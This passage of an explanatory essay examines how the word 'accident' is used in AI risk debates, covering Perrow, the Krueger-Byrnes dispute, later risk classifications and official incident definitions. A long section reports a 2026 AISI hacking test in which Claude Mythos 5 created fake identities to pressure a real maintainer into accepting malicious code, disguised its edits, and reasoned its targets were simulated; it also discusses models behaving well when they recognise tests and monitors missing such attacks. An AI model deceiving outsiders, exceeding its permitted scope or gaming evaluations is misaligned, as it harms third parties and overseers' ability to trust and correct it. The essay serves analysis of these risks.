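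The criticism of looking only at the last step fairly applies to the machine learning meaning of "accident", since the usual remedy there is a better objective or better training. It applies less to accident research in general, because sociologists had studied structural causes for decades and called the results accidents. Vaughan doubted that firing people at NASA would help, for the same kind of reason that Zwetsloot and Dafoe give, and Perrow wanted to change companies' incentives.

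The structural perspective is broader than Perrow's definition in one respect. It covers harm from a technology that works exactly as planned, such as the railroads, whereas Perrow's definition requires at least two failures.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later essay on which the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone collaborated, cautions against treating structural risk as a third category beside accidents and misuse. Incentives contribute to many accidents and many cases of misuse, so the categories would overlap. The essay recommends asking how much incentives contribute to a particular danger instead of what share of AI risk is structural. Its lead writer later commented that when something goes wrong, the cause can be malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often a mixture.

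### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, who had discussed Perrow's theory with Critch in 2020, thought that the division also protected people who deserved blame. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, was writing about existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. His argument has four steps:

1. Calling a harm an accident suggests that nobody could have predicted it.
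2. The danger from AI is obvious, even if nobody can predict exactly how a system will fail.
3. People who go ahead despite an obvious danger are negligent or reckless, whatever their intentions.
4. Calling the result an accident therefore excuses them.

"Misuse" would be wrong too, because it suggests someone trying to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. Krueger thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some extra risk to humanity for a large personal benefit. He expects this with any technology that can greatly harm outsiders, unless governments regulate it. He later explained that he mainly objected to presenting "accident" and "misuse" as the only possibilities.

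The third step is convincing because a company, like the man who dug the trench for his geraniums, can be negligent without foreseeing the particular harm that occurs. The second step is easier to dispute. Some developers sincerely believe the danger is small, and whether they are negligent depends on whether a careful person could believe that. A danger may also have been less obvious beforehand than it later seems, as Perrow argued about Three Mile Island.

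A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* listed five legal categories that help show where Krueger and Steven Byrnes disagree about the meaning of "accident". The table applies the categories to a robot that breaks vases and compares the two meanings. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied to Krueger, wanted the word to cover every bad outcome of behavior that the designers never wanted, no matter how reckless they had been.

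| Legal category | What the robot's makers wanted or knew | An accident for Krueger? | An accident for Byrnes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | They wanted it to break vases | No | No |
| Oblique intent | They knew that it would, as a side effect | No | Yes |
| Recklessness | They knew that it might | No | Yes |
| Negligence | They did not know, but should have | No | Yes |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected them to know | Yes | Yes |

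They agree about deliberate harm and about harm that nobody could have been expected to foresee, but they disagree about unintended harm that someone could have been expected to foresee. Krueger expects most of the danger to be of this last kind.

### What an engineer hears

Several people who replied to Krueger rejected his first step. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, associated the word "accident" with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", which he thought was how industrial accidents usually happen. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, pointed out that people in aviation always call crashes accidents, although everyone knows they sometimes happen and manufacturers usually take the danger very seriously. He cited Leveson, whose definition allows an accident to be expected.

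Seb Farquhar replied that Wentworth and Krueger might not disagree, because a danger can be obvious without anyone being negligent. Wentworth's wording covers crashes into a careful road crew's barriers, whereas Krueger was talking about crews that leave the trench unlit. But many industrial accidents involve negligence, and engineers still call them accidents, so Farquhar's suggestion only partly reconciles the two.

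Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, made the opposite argument about blame. He wrote that when a company's product fails, calling the failure an accident tends to make people ask why the company had not dealt with the problem. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. Shah thought the word "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that the situation was at fault rather than any particular person or organization.

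Krueger called this a good point but gave a different reason for his position. He said that blaming developers leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful. This concern is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with his original post, where he objected that "accident" lets developers off too lightly. In the reply, he worried that talk of accidents puts too much of the responsibility on them. The word could have both effects on different audiences, but then replacing it would not have a predictable effect on blame.

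Byrnes gave examples from ordinary speech in which calling something an accident does not rule out blame. If a man drives with his eyes closed on a dare and hits the front of a store, people can say he hit it accidentally and still think he is an idiot. President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and blamed a lot of people.

Girasek's telephone survey gives each side some support, since most respondents thought accidents were unpredictable, as Krueger assumed, but also preventable. A listener who thinks a harm was preventable has a reason to ask who should have prevented it, so calling it an accident probably excuses people less than Krueger feared. This is only an inference, and the survey covered the American public in the 1990s, not AI researchers.

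The industrial meaning can even support Krueger's aims. In May 2023, the forum post *Proposal* recommended calling unaligned AI an accident risk, by analogy with heavy machinery. Society does not let a factory run dangerous machines just because the owner means well or an expert has a brilliant safety plan; it also expects formal risk management. Someone who associates "accident" with factory inspectors will want more regulation, though the word may lead people who think of a spilled drink to want none.

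### From "accident" to "crash"

Olivier Coutu, another commenter, compared the dispute to an older one in road safety, where many professionals have stopped using the word "accident". Coutu thought that someone who says "it was an accident" is asking for less blame, like a child who has carelessly broken a vase. Byrnes replied that the parents would probably answer, "Well you should have been more careful!", blaming the child while accepting that it was an accident.

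In road safety, the usual replacement for "accident" is "crash", though some insurers prefer "collision". Both words describe what physically happened and leave open questions of intention, foresight and fault, so a driver who rams a crowd on purpose has also caused a crash. That ambiguity rarely matters to road safety professionals, because very few crashes are deliberate, but people who write about AI often need to say whether anyone wanted the harm. Byrnes found that newcomers kept assuming he was worried about people who would use AI to kill everyone, even after he had told them 25 times that he was not.

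The commenters who looked for an equivalent of "crash" ran into this problem. One suggested "disaster", and Bensinger answered that deliberately using AI to kill many people would also be a disaster. Another suggested "recklessness" or "gross negligence". Bensinger thought that machine learning researchers would not feel reckless at work and would conclude that the warning was for somebody else. Such terms would also shift attention from the properties of the AI to the psychology of its developers.

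Bensinger complained that "accident" sounds minor, because people use it for things like a broken plate. He still preferred it to "recklessness" because "accident" is vaguer. Krueger suggested that "unintentional" would be better in most cases, which seems the best proposal. "Unintended harm" lets Byrnes exclude deliberate killing without implying that the harm was small or unpredictable. It also leaves open whether the developers were negligent, which a writer can argue separately.

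Words that assign blame in advance may also focus attention on individuals. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator, although the NTSB had also criticized Uber and Arizona. If "negligence" became the standard term for AI disasters, people might again look first for a negligent individual close to the event, which would work against Krueger's other aim of drawing attention to incentives.

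### Disagreements that a new word would not settle

To find out how much of the dispute was about language, Byrnes asked Krueger to imagine a browser extension that replaced every "accident" with a phrase meaning an incident that the people who started the AI had not specifically intended or desired. He then asked whether the texts Krueger disliked would still be wrong.

Krueger said that they would still cause confusion, because people who write "accident" often then reason as if nobody could have foreseen the harm. If so, the mistake is in the reasoning, and a new word would at least make it easier to notice. He also objected that the replacement phrase assumes a catastrophe would come from one AI that somebody switches on. This is a disagreement about causes, since a catastrophe could also develop from many systems and decisions, none disastrous alone.

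Byrnes partly agreed. He described a war in which both sides' AIs try to win, as the generals want, and between them kill everyone. No AI disobeys its designers and neither side has to be a villain, so Byrnes accepted that "accident" and "misuse" do not cover all the ways AI could destroy humanity. He considered such cases less central than an AI that seeks power against its designers' wishes. Krueger thought the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural. He recommended *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* to his readers, although it advises against estimates of this sort. A more precise claim would be that changing incentives would reduce the risk more than improving the technology would.

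The best argument for keeping some division is that different causes call for different remedies. A commenter called zeshen gave the example of guns. Better safety procedures can stop an actor from mistaking a real gun for a prop, laws and security can make school shootings less likely, and better international relations can prevent wars. Krueger conceded that such distinctions may help in a few contexts, but thought AI was too unlike guns for the comparison to be useful. He did not explain the difference. The causes may be harder to separate in AI, because a company racing its rivals may skip tests that would have revealed a technical fault.

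The sharpest disagreement about remedies concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Byrnes had charted how a single team could build an AGI without causing a catastrophe. The chart assumed a technical manual for doing so safely, and showed failure to follow the manual as a separate problem. Krueger objected that nobody has to build AGI. Krueger also thought the chart was wrong to separate following the manual from coordinating everyone, since even a perfect manual would not help if competition kept developers from following it.

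Krueger thought people would agree much more easily never to build AGI than to build it only once it was safe. Byrnes thought they might manage to delay AGI but not to ban it permanently, so somebody would eventually need the manual. A complete ban would be simpler to enforce, because inspectors would not have to decide whether a project was safe enough, but every country would have to give up the benefits of AGI as well as the dangers.

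## Harm the system itself pursues, and how later classifications divide the word

Krueger and Byrnes disagreed about reckless developers, but both judged an event by what people had intended or known. AI agents complicate this because an agent can form and carry out a plan to deceive somebody without being told to. A plan here means a series of steps toward a goal, and the agent does not have to be conscious or want anything in the way a person does.

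### Whose intention counts

The only intentions that matter under the 2016 definition are the designers'. Suppose the cleaning robot sets off a false fire alarm to send a janitor away so that it can cover its camera undisturbed, and the janitor falls on the stairs. The designers did not want this to happen. If a badly chosen reward led to the false alarm, the fall is a machine learning accident, even though the robot planned the deception.

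Ordinary speech is less clear about such cases. If a horse learns to open its stable latch, wanders onto a road and causes a crash, most people would call the crash an accident, even though the horse opened the latch on purpose. They would not call it an accident if a stable hand had opened the latch to spite the owner. The owner intended neither crash, so the difference seems to be that people hold the stable hand responsible but not the horse. An AI agent resembles the horse because no court can punish it, but it can also lie about what it is doing, as the stable hand can.

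Judging accidents only by the designers' intentions is practical because an investigator can ask the designers what they wanted and read what they wrote at the time, whereas it is hard to establish what a model was trying to do. But this approach gives clumsiness and deception the same label, though they call for different precautions. Inspections give a fair picture of the damage from a clumsy robot, which breaks vases whether or not anyone is watching, but they may never reveal the damage from a robot that hides the pieces.

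### An attack during a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests how well AI models can hack. In July 2026 it had seven models try to break into simulated computer networks, in a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model acted against real people and organizations outside the simulation in ten of those runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

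In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project that had nothing to do with the test. The model created false identities and used them to press a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, and a maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

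AISI's choices made this possible. It had given the models internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people, and its monitoring could not flag or block such actions as they happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted scope. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved.

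These choices don't fully explain what the model did. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and in some runs it acted this way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that in the most serious run, the model tried permitted methods first and failed, then chose the project without adequately checking whether it had anything to do with the test network. AISI had given Mythos 5 the connection, so it did not have to escape, unlike the models that broke into Hugging Face the same month.

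The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. AISI was assessing these agents independently, so this part of the event most resembles the unplanned interactions Perrow described.

### Did the model know that its target was real?

During the attack, Mythos 5 said the people it was targeting were simulated. If this was an honest mistake, the model resembles an actor who fires a real gun believing it is a prop. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at AISI by replaying the run in a simulation from the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its earlier work, such as that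 the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when the researchers let it continue, it went on with the attack in all 25 replays that had all 16 clarifications. Adding a section that told the model not to attack worked far better than giving it information about the harm, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

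Other models showed the same inconsistency. Six of the seven that the researchers compared often kept attacking in situations where, if asked, they said that this would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap between answers and behavior was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They took this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it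 carry on with the task. Some of this one-sidedness would appear even without a bias, because the maintainer was real and a model that concluded so had good reasons available and less need for bad ones. The stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable models from the same company.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays from early points in the run, the model began the attack 83% of the time. This fell to 13% when the researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% if the transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggested a kind of "momentum" as an explanation.

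Momentum could explain why AISI's clarifications had so little effect, since AISI added them when the model was about to submit the code. But the timing may not be the whole explanation, because Anthropic edited the model's own reasoning, while AISI edited a summary of the facts.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how common the behavior was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, even though it had never exceeded its permitted scope in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face break-in. The comparison is imperfect because in 89% of AISI's runs the model stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently on the real internet.

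Of two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. AISI considers this possible, but the later models were much more likely to recognize that the challenges tested their alignment, that is, whether they act as people intend. They may have behaved well because they recognized the test, like the robot that passes its inspections.

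### Applying the older definitions

The event meets part of the 2016 definition, because neither Anthropic nor AISI intended the model to act against outsiders, although AISI did want it to hack. The definition also requires harm, which AISI did not find, and a cause in the objective or the training. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a cause in the training, which they think may have favored models that reach convenient conclusions because those models complete more tasks. They had no access to information about the training and call their evidence relatively indirect. If they are right, and if the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged users' computers, that damage would have been a machine learning accident.

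In Perrow's scheme, the event was too harmless to be an accident. Even a more harmful version would only partly fit his idea of a system accident. AISI had not expected models to use the internet connection against real people, and the runs interacted in an unplanned way. But the attack was not tightly coupled to its consequences, because a maintainer had time to examine the code and reject it. AISI noted that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

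AISI and Anthropic mostly used other words. AISI declared a "security incident" on July 28, the day it discovered the activity, and its public report in August described the behavior as "unsanctioned". In October, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote of "failures of alignment". Anthropic wrote of "unauthorized actions" in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and of "unsanctioned actions", meaning actions beyond the test's intended scope, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic reserved the milder phrase "unintended model actions" for a separate group of less serious cases, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

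Word choice affects whose intention a reader thinks of. "Unsanctioned" and "unauthorized" mean that nobody gave permission, and leave open what the model was trying to do. "Alignment" also refers to people's intentions, since UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines it as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. "Dishonesty" describes the model's own conduct, and would not apply to a robot accidentally knocking over a vase.

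Outside commentators described the attack both as an accident and as the agents' own doing. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". The headline of Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described the agents as going "rogue". These descriptions are compatible, because the attack can be an accident on AISI's part and a deliberate act by the model.

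### Classifications since 2023

Later writers on AI risk often put deliberate acts by a model in a separate category. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety divided the dangers into malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. They put accidents under organizational risks, where they discussed *Challenger*, Chernobyl and Three Mile Island and recommended a better safety culture. Their use of "accident" is therefore closer to that of Perrow and Reason than to that of Amodei and colleagues.

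The "rogue AIs" category covers systems that pursue goals their developers did not want, including by deceiving people or seeking power. It also covers "proxy gaming", another name for reward hacking. A robot covering its camera is a standard example of an accident in the 2016 sense, but here it falls under rogue AIs, even though the robot has not escaped or turned against anyone.

Some wrong objectives still count as accidents under the later classification. Hendrycks and his co-authors report that OpenAI researchers once reversed the sign of a reward by mistake, so training favored the text they least wanted and the model became more and more offensive overnight. In the 2016 sense, this and the covered camera are both accidents caused by a wrong objective function. The later classification separates a mistake by the staff from the general difficulty of specifying a goal. The distinction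 helps in choosing a remedy, because a second person checking the code could catch a reversed sign but might see nothing wrong with a reward for a clean-looking floor.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment means that an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, whereas in a mistake the system does not know that its output will cause the harm. The paper's example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.

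The distinction affects which safeguards developers need. Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and backup systems, can deal with most mistakes. But a model that knowingly does harm may also try to defeat the tests, so developers also need safeguards that work even if the model resists them.

The AISI case shows how hard the distinction can be to apply. Mythos 5's statements during the attack suggest that it mistook a real person for a simulated one, but its answers in the replays suggest that it knew the person was real and attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11% to 57% of the replays in which they attacked, depending on the model. Shah's two categories have no obvious place for a failure to consider harm at all. Someone who fires a gun without asking whether it is loaded is neither knowingly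 doing harm nor making a reasonable mistake.

An investigator who relies on the model's written reasoning will probably count too many incidents as mistakes. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that one of its monitoring programs would probably have missed a similar attack by Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation. Models sometimes say this in real use too, and OpenAI reported it in 0.76% of the internal traffic it examined.

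In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also treat accidents and misalignment as separate risks, alongside arms races, misuse and broader social risks. "Normal" means that AI resembles earlier technologies such as electricity, which spread gradually and remained under human control. It does not refer to Perrow's normal accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies that develop and deploy AI to do most of the accident prevention, as in other industries, and they regard catastrophic misalignment as much more speculative.

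A case like the AISI test falls between accident and misalignment. The model acted against the wishes of everyone involved, which sounds like misalignment, but the likely harm was far smaller than the catastrophes Narayanan and Kapoor discuss under that heading. They could reasonably call it an accident and point out that an ordinary precaution, a careful human reviewer, stopped it. Someone more worried about misalignment could reply that the reviewer might not stop a more capable model. Both sides would then agree on the facts of this test but disagree about future models.

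The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups both kinds of harm under "malfunctions", which include unreliable output as well as loss of control over an AI system. Its other main categories are malicious use and systemic risks. This scheme is close to the old division into misuse and accidents, with systemic risks added. However, "malfunction" suggests that something is broken, which isn't true of the robot that covers its camera.

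### Official terms that avoid the word

Lawmakers and international bodies have generally preferred "incident" to "accident". Unlike Perrow, who used "incident" for damage confined to a part or unit, they define it mainly by its consequences. Officials can therefore require a company to report an event without first determining what information the model had.

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition has applied since February 2025, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. The Act's main requirements for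 "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants, do not apply yet.

In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published non-binding definitions that give governments a common vocabulary. An "AI incident" is an event in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads to harm such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. An "AI hazard" is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The word "use" includes deliberate misuse, so a criminal who uses AI to fake a voice and rob someone causes an AI incident, but not an accident in any of the senses discussed so far.

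The OECD also uses "hazard" differently from Leveson and Thomas. Leveson and Thomas mean a dangerous condition of a system, such as a car being too close to an obstacle. In the OECD's sense, a hazard can also be an event, such as a near miss.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state, normally within 15 days. The first is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", the second is harm from a catastrophic risk, and the third is unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. The fourth is a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially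 higher risk of catastrophe.

The fourth kind is unusual because it depends on the model's conduct and doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. It still would not cover the attack in AISI's test, because Mythos 5 deceived an outside maintainer and not its developer. The other kinds require harm that did not occur. AISI called the event a "serious incident" in October, but in the ordinary sense of the words. The EU Act's definition would not cover the event even if the law applied to a British government test, because the definition requires one of the listed harms. The OECD's "hazard" fits best, since the code could plausibly have caused harm if the maintainer had accepted it.

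### The same two events under each scheme

Two invented events help to compare the schemes. In the first, one of the largest models is supposed to speed up an office's computers. It uses false identities to get malicious code into a program that hospitals also use, and a patient dies when a hospital's computers stop. The investigators blame the model's training and find no other failure. The second is the wrong dose from the mail-order pharmacy, where a database breakdown blurred a prescription and disabled the check on the dose.

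| Scheme | A model deceives people and a patient dies | Several failures combine and a patient gets the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Accident | Accident, because the reward favored guessing |
| Perrow | Component failure accident | System accident |
| Hendrycks and co-authors, 2023 | Rogue AI | Accident, under organizational risks |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Misalignment if the model knew of the harm, otherwise a mistake | Mistake |
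| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Misalignment or accident | Accident |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| OECD | AI incident | AI incident |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident, if this counts as loss of control | Not covered, because the model that reads prescriptions is too small |

The official terms mostly treat the two events alike, while risk classifications mostly separate them, because they serve different purposes. A regulator who wants to hear about every patient harmed by AI needs a category that a company can apply within days. To prevent the next case, a researcher needs to know whether to work on the model's training or on the connection between the scanner and the database.

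### Why counts of accidents are hard to compare

A change of classification can make the number of accidents seem to rise or fall even when the harms are the same. Suppose a country records 70 unintended harms from AI in one year, all traceable to a wrong objective or faulty training. The model caused 60 of them unknowingly and 10 knowingly. The next year the total is again 70, but 40 were caused unknowingly and 30 knowingly.

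| What is counted | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning accidents in the 2016 sense | 70 | 70 |
| Mistakes in Shah and colleagues' sense | 60 | 40 |
| Misalignment in Shah and colleagues' sense | 10 | 30 |

A minister who equated accidents with mistakes could truthfully announce that accidents had fallen by a third, even though harm that models knowingly caused had tripled in the same period. Someone who counted accidents in the 2016 sense would see no change and miss both trends. An OECD-style count of incidents would also include people's misuse of AI, so it could rise because of a wave of fraud even if every model became safer.

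The number of incidents reported depends as much on the unit counted as on the definition. AISI declared one security incident, in which it found 10 runs with unsanctioned actions and 19 separate actions. It stressed that the 19 were not separate incidents, because most came from one sustained effort by one agent. A journalist could correctly report any of these numbers, while a register limited to events that caused harm would include none of these events.

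Rates have similar problems. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, while all seven models together did so in 10 of 122, or 8%. Neither rate estimates how often this would happen in ordinary use, where the filters are on and the tasks are usually possible. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents used accounts that another had left behind. If one agent's messages drew three others into an attack, counting four accidents would overstate how often such attacks begin, but a count of one would not show how far the attack spread.
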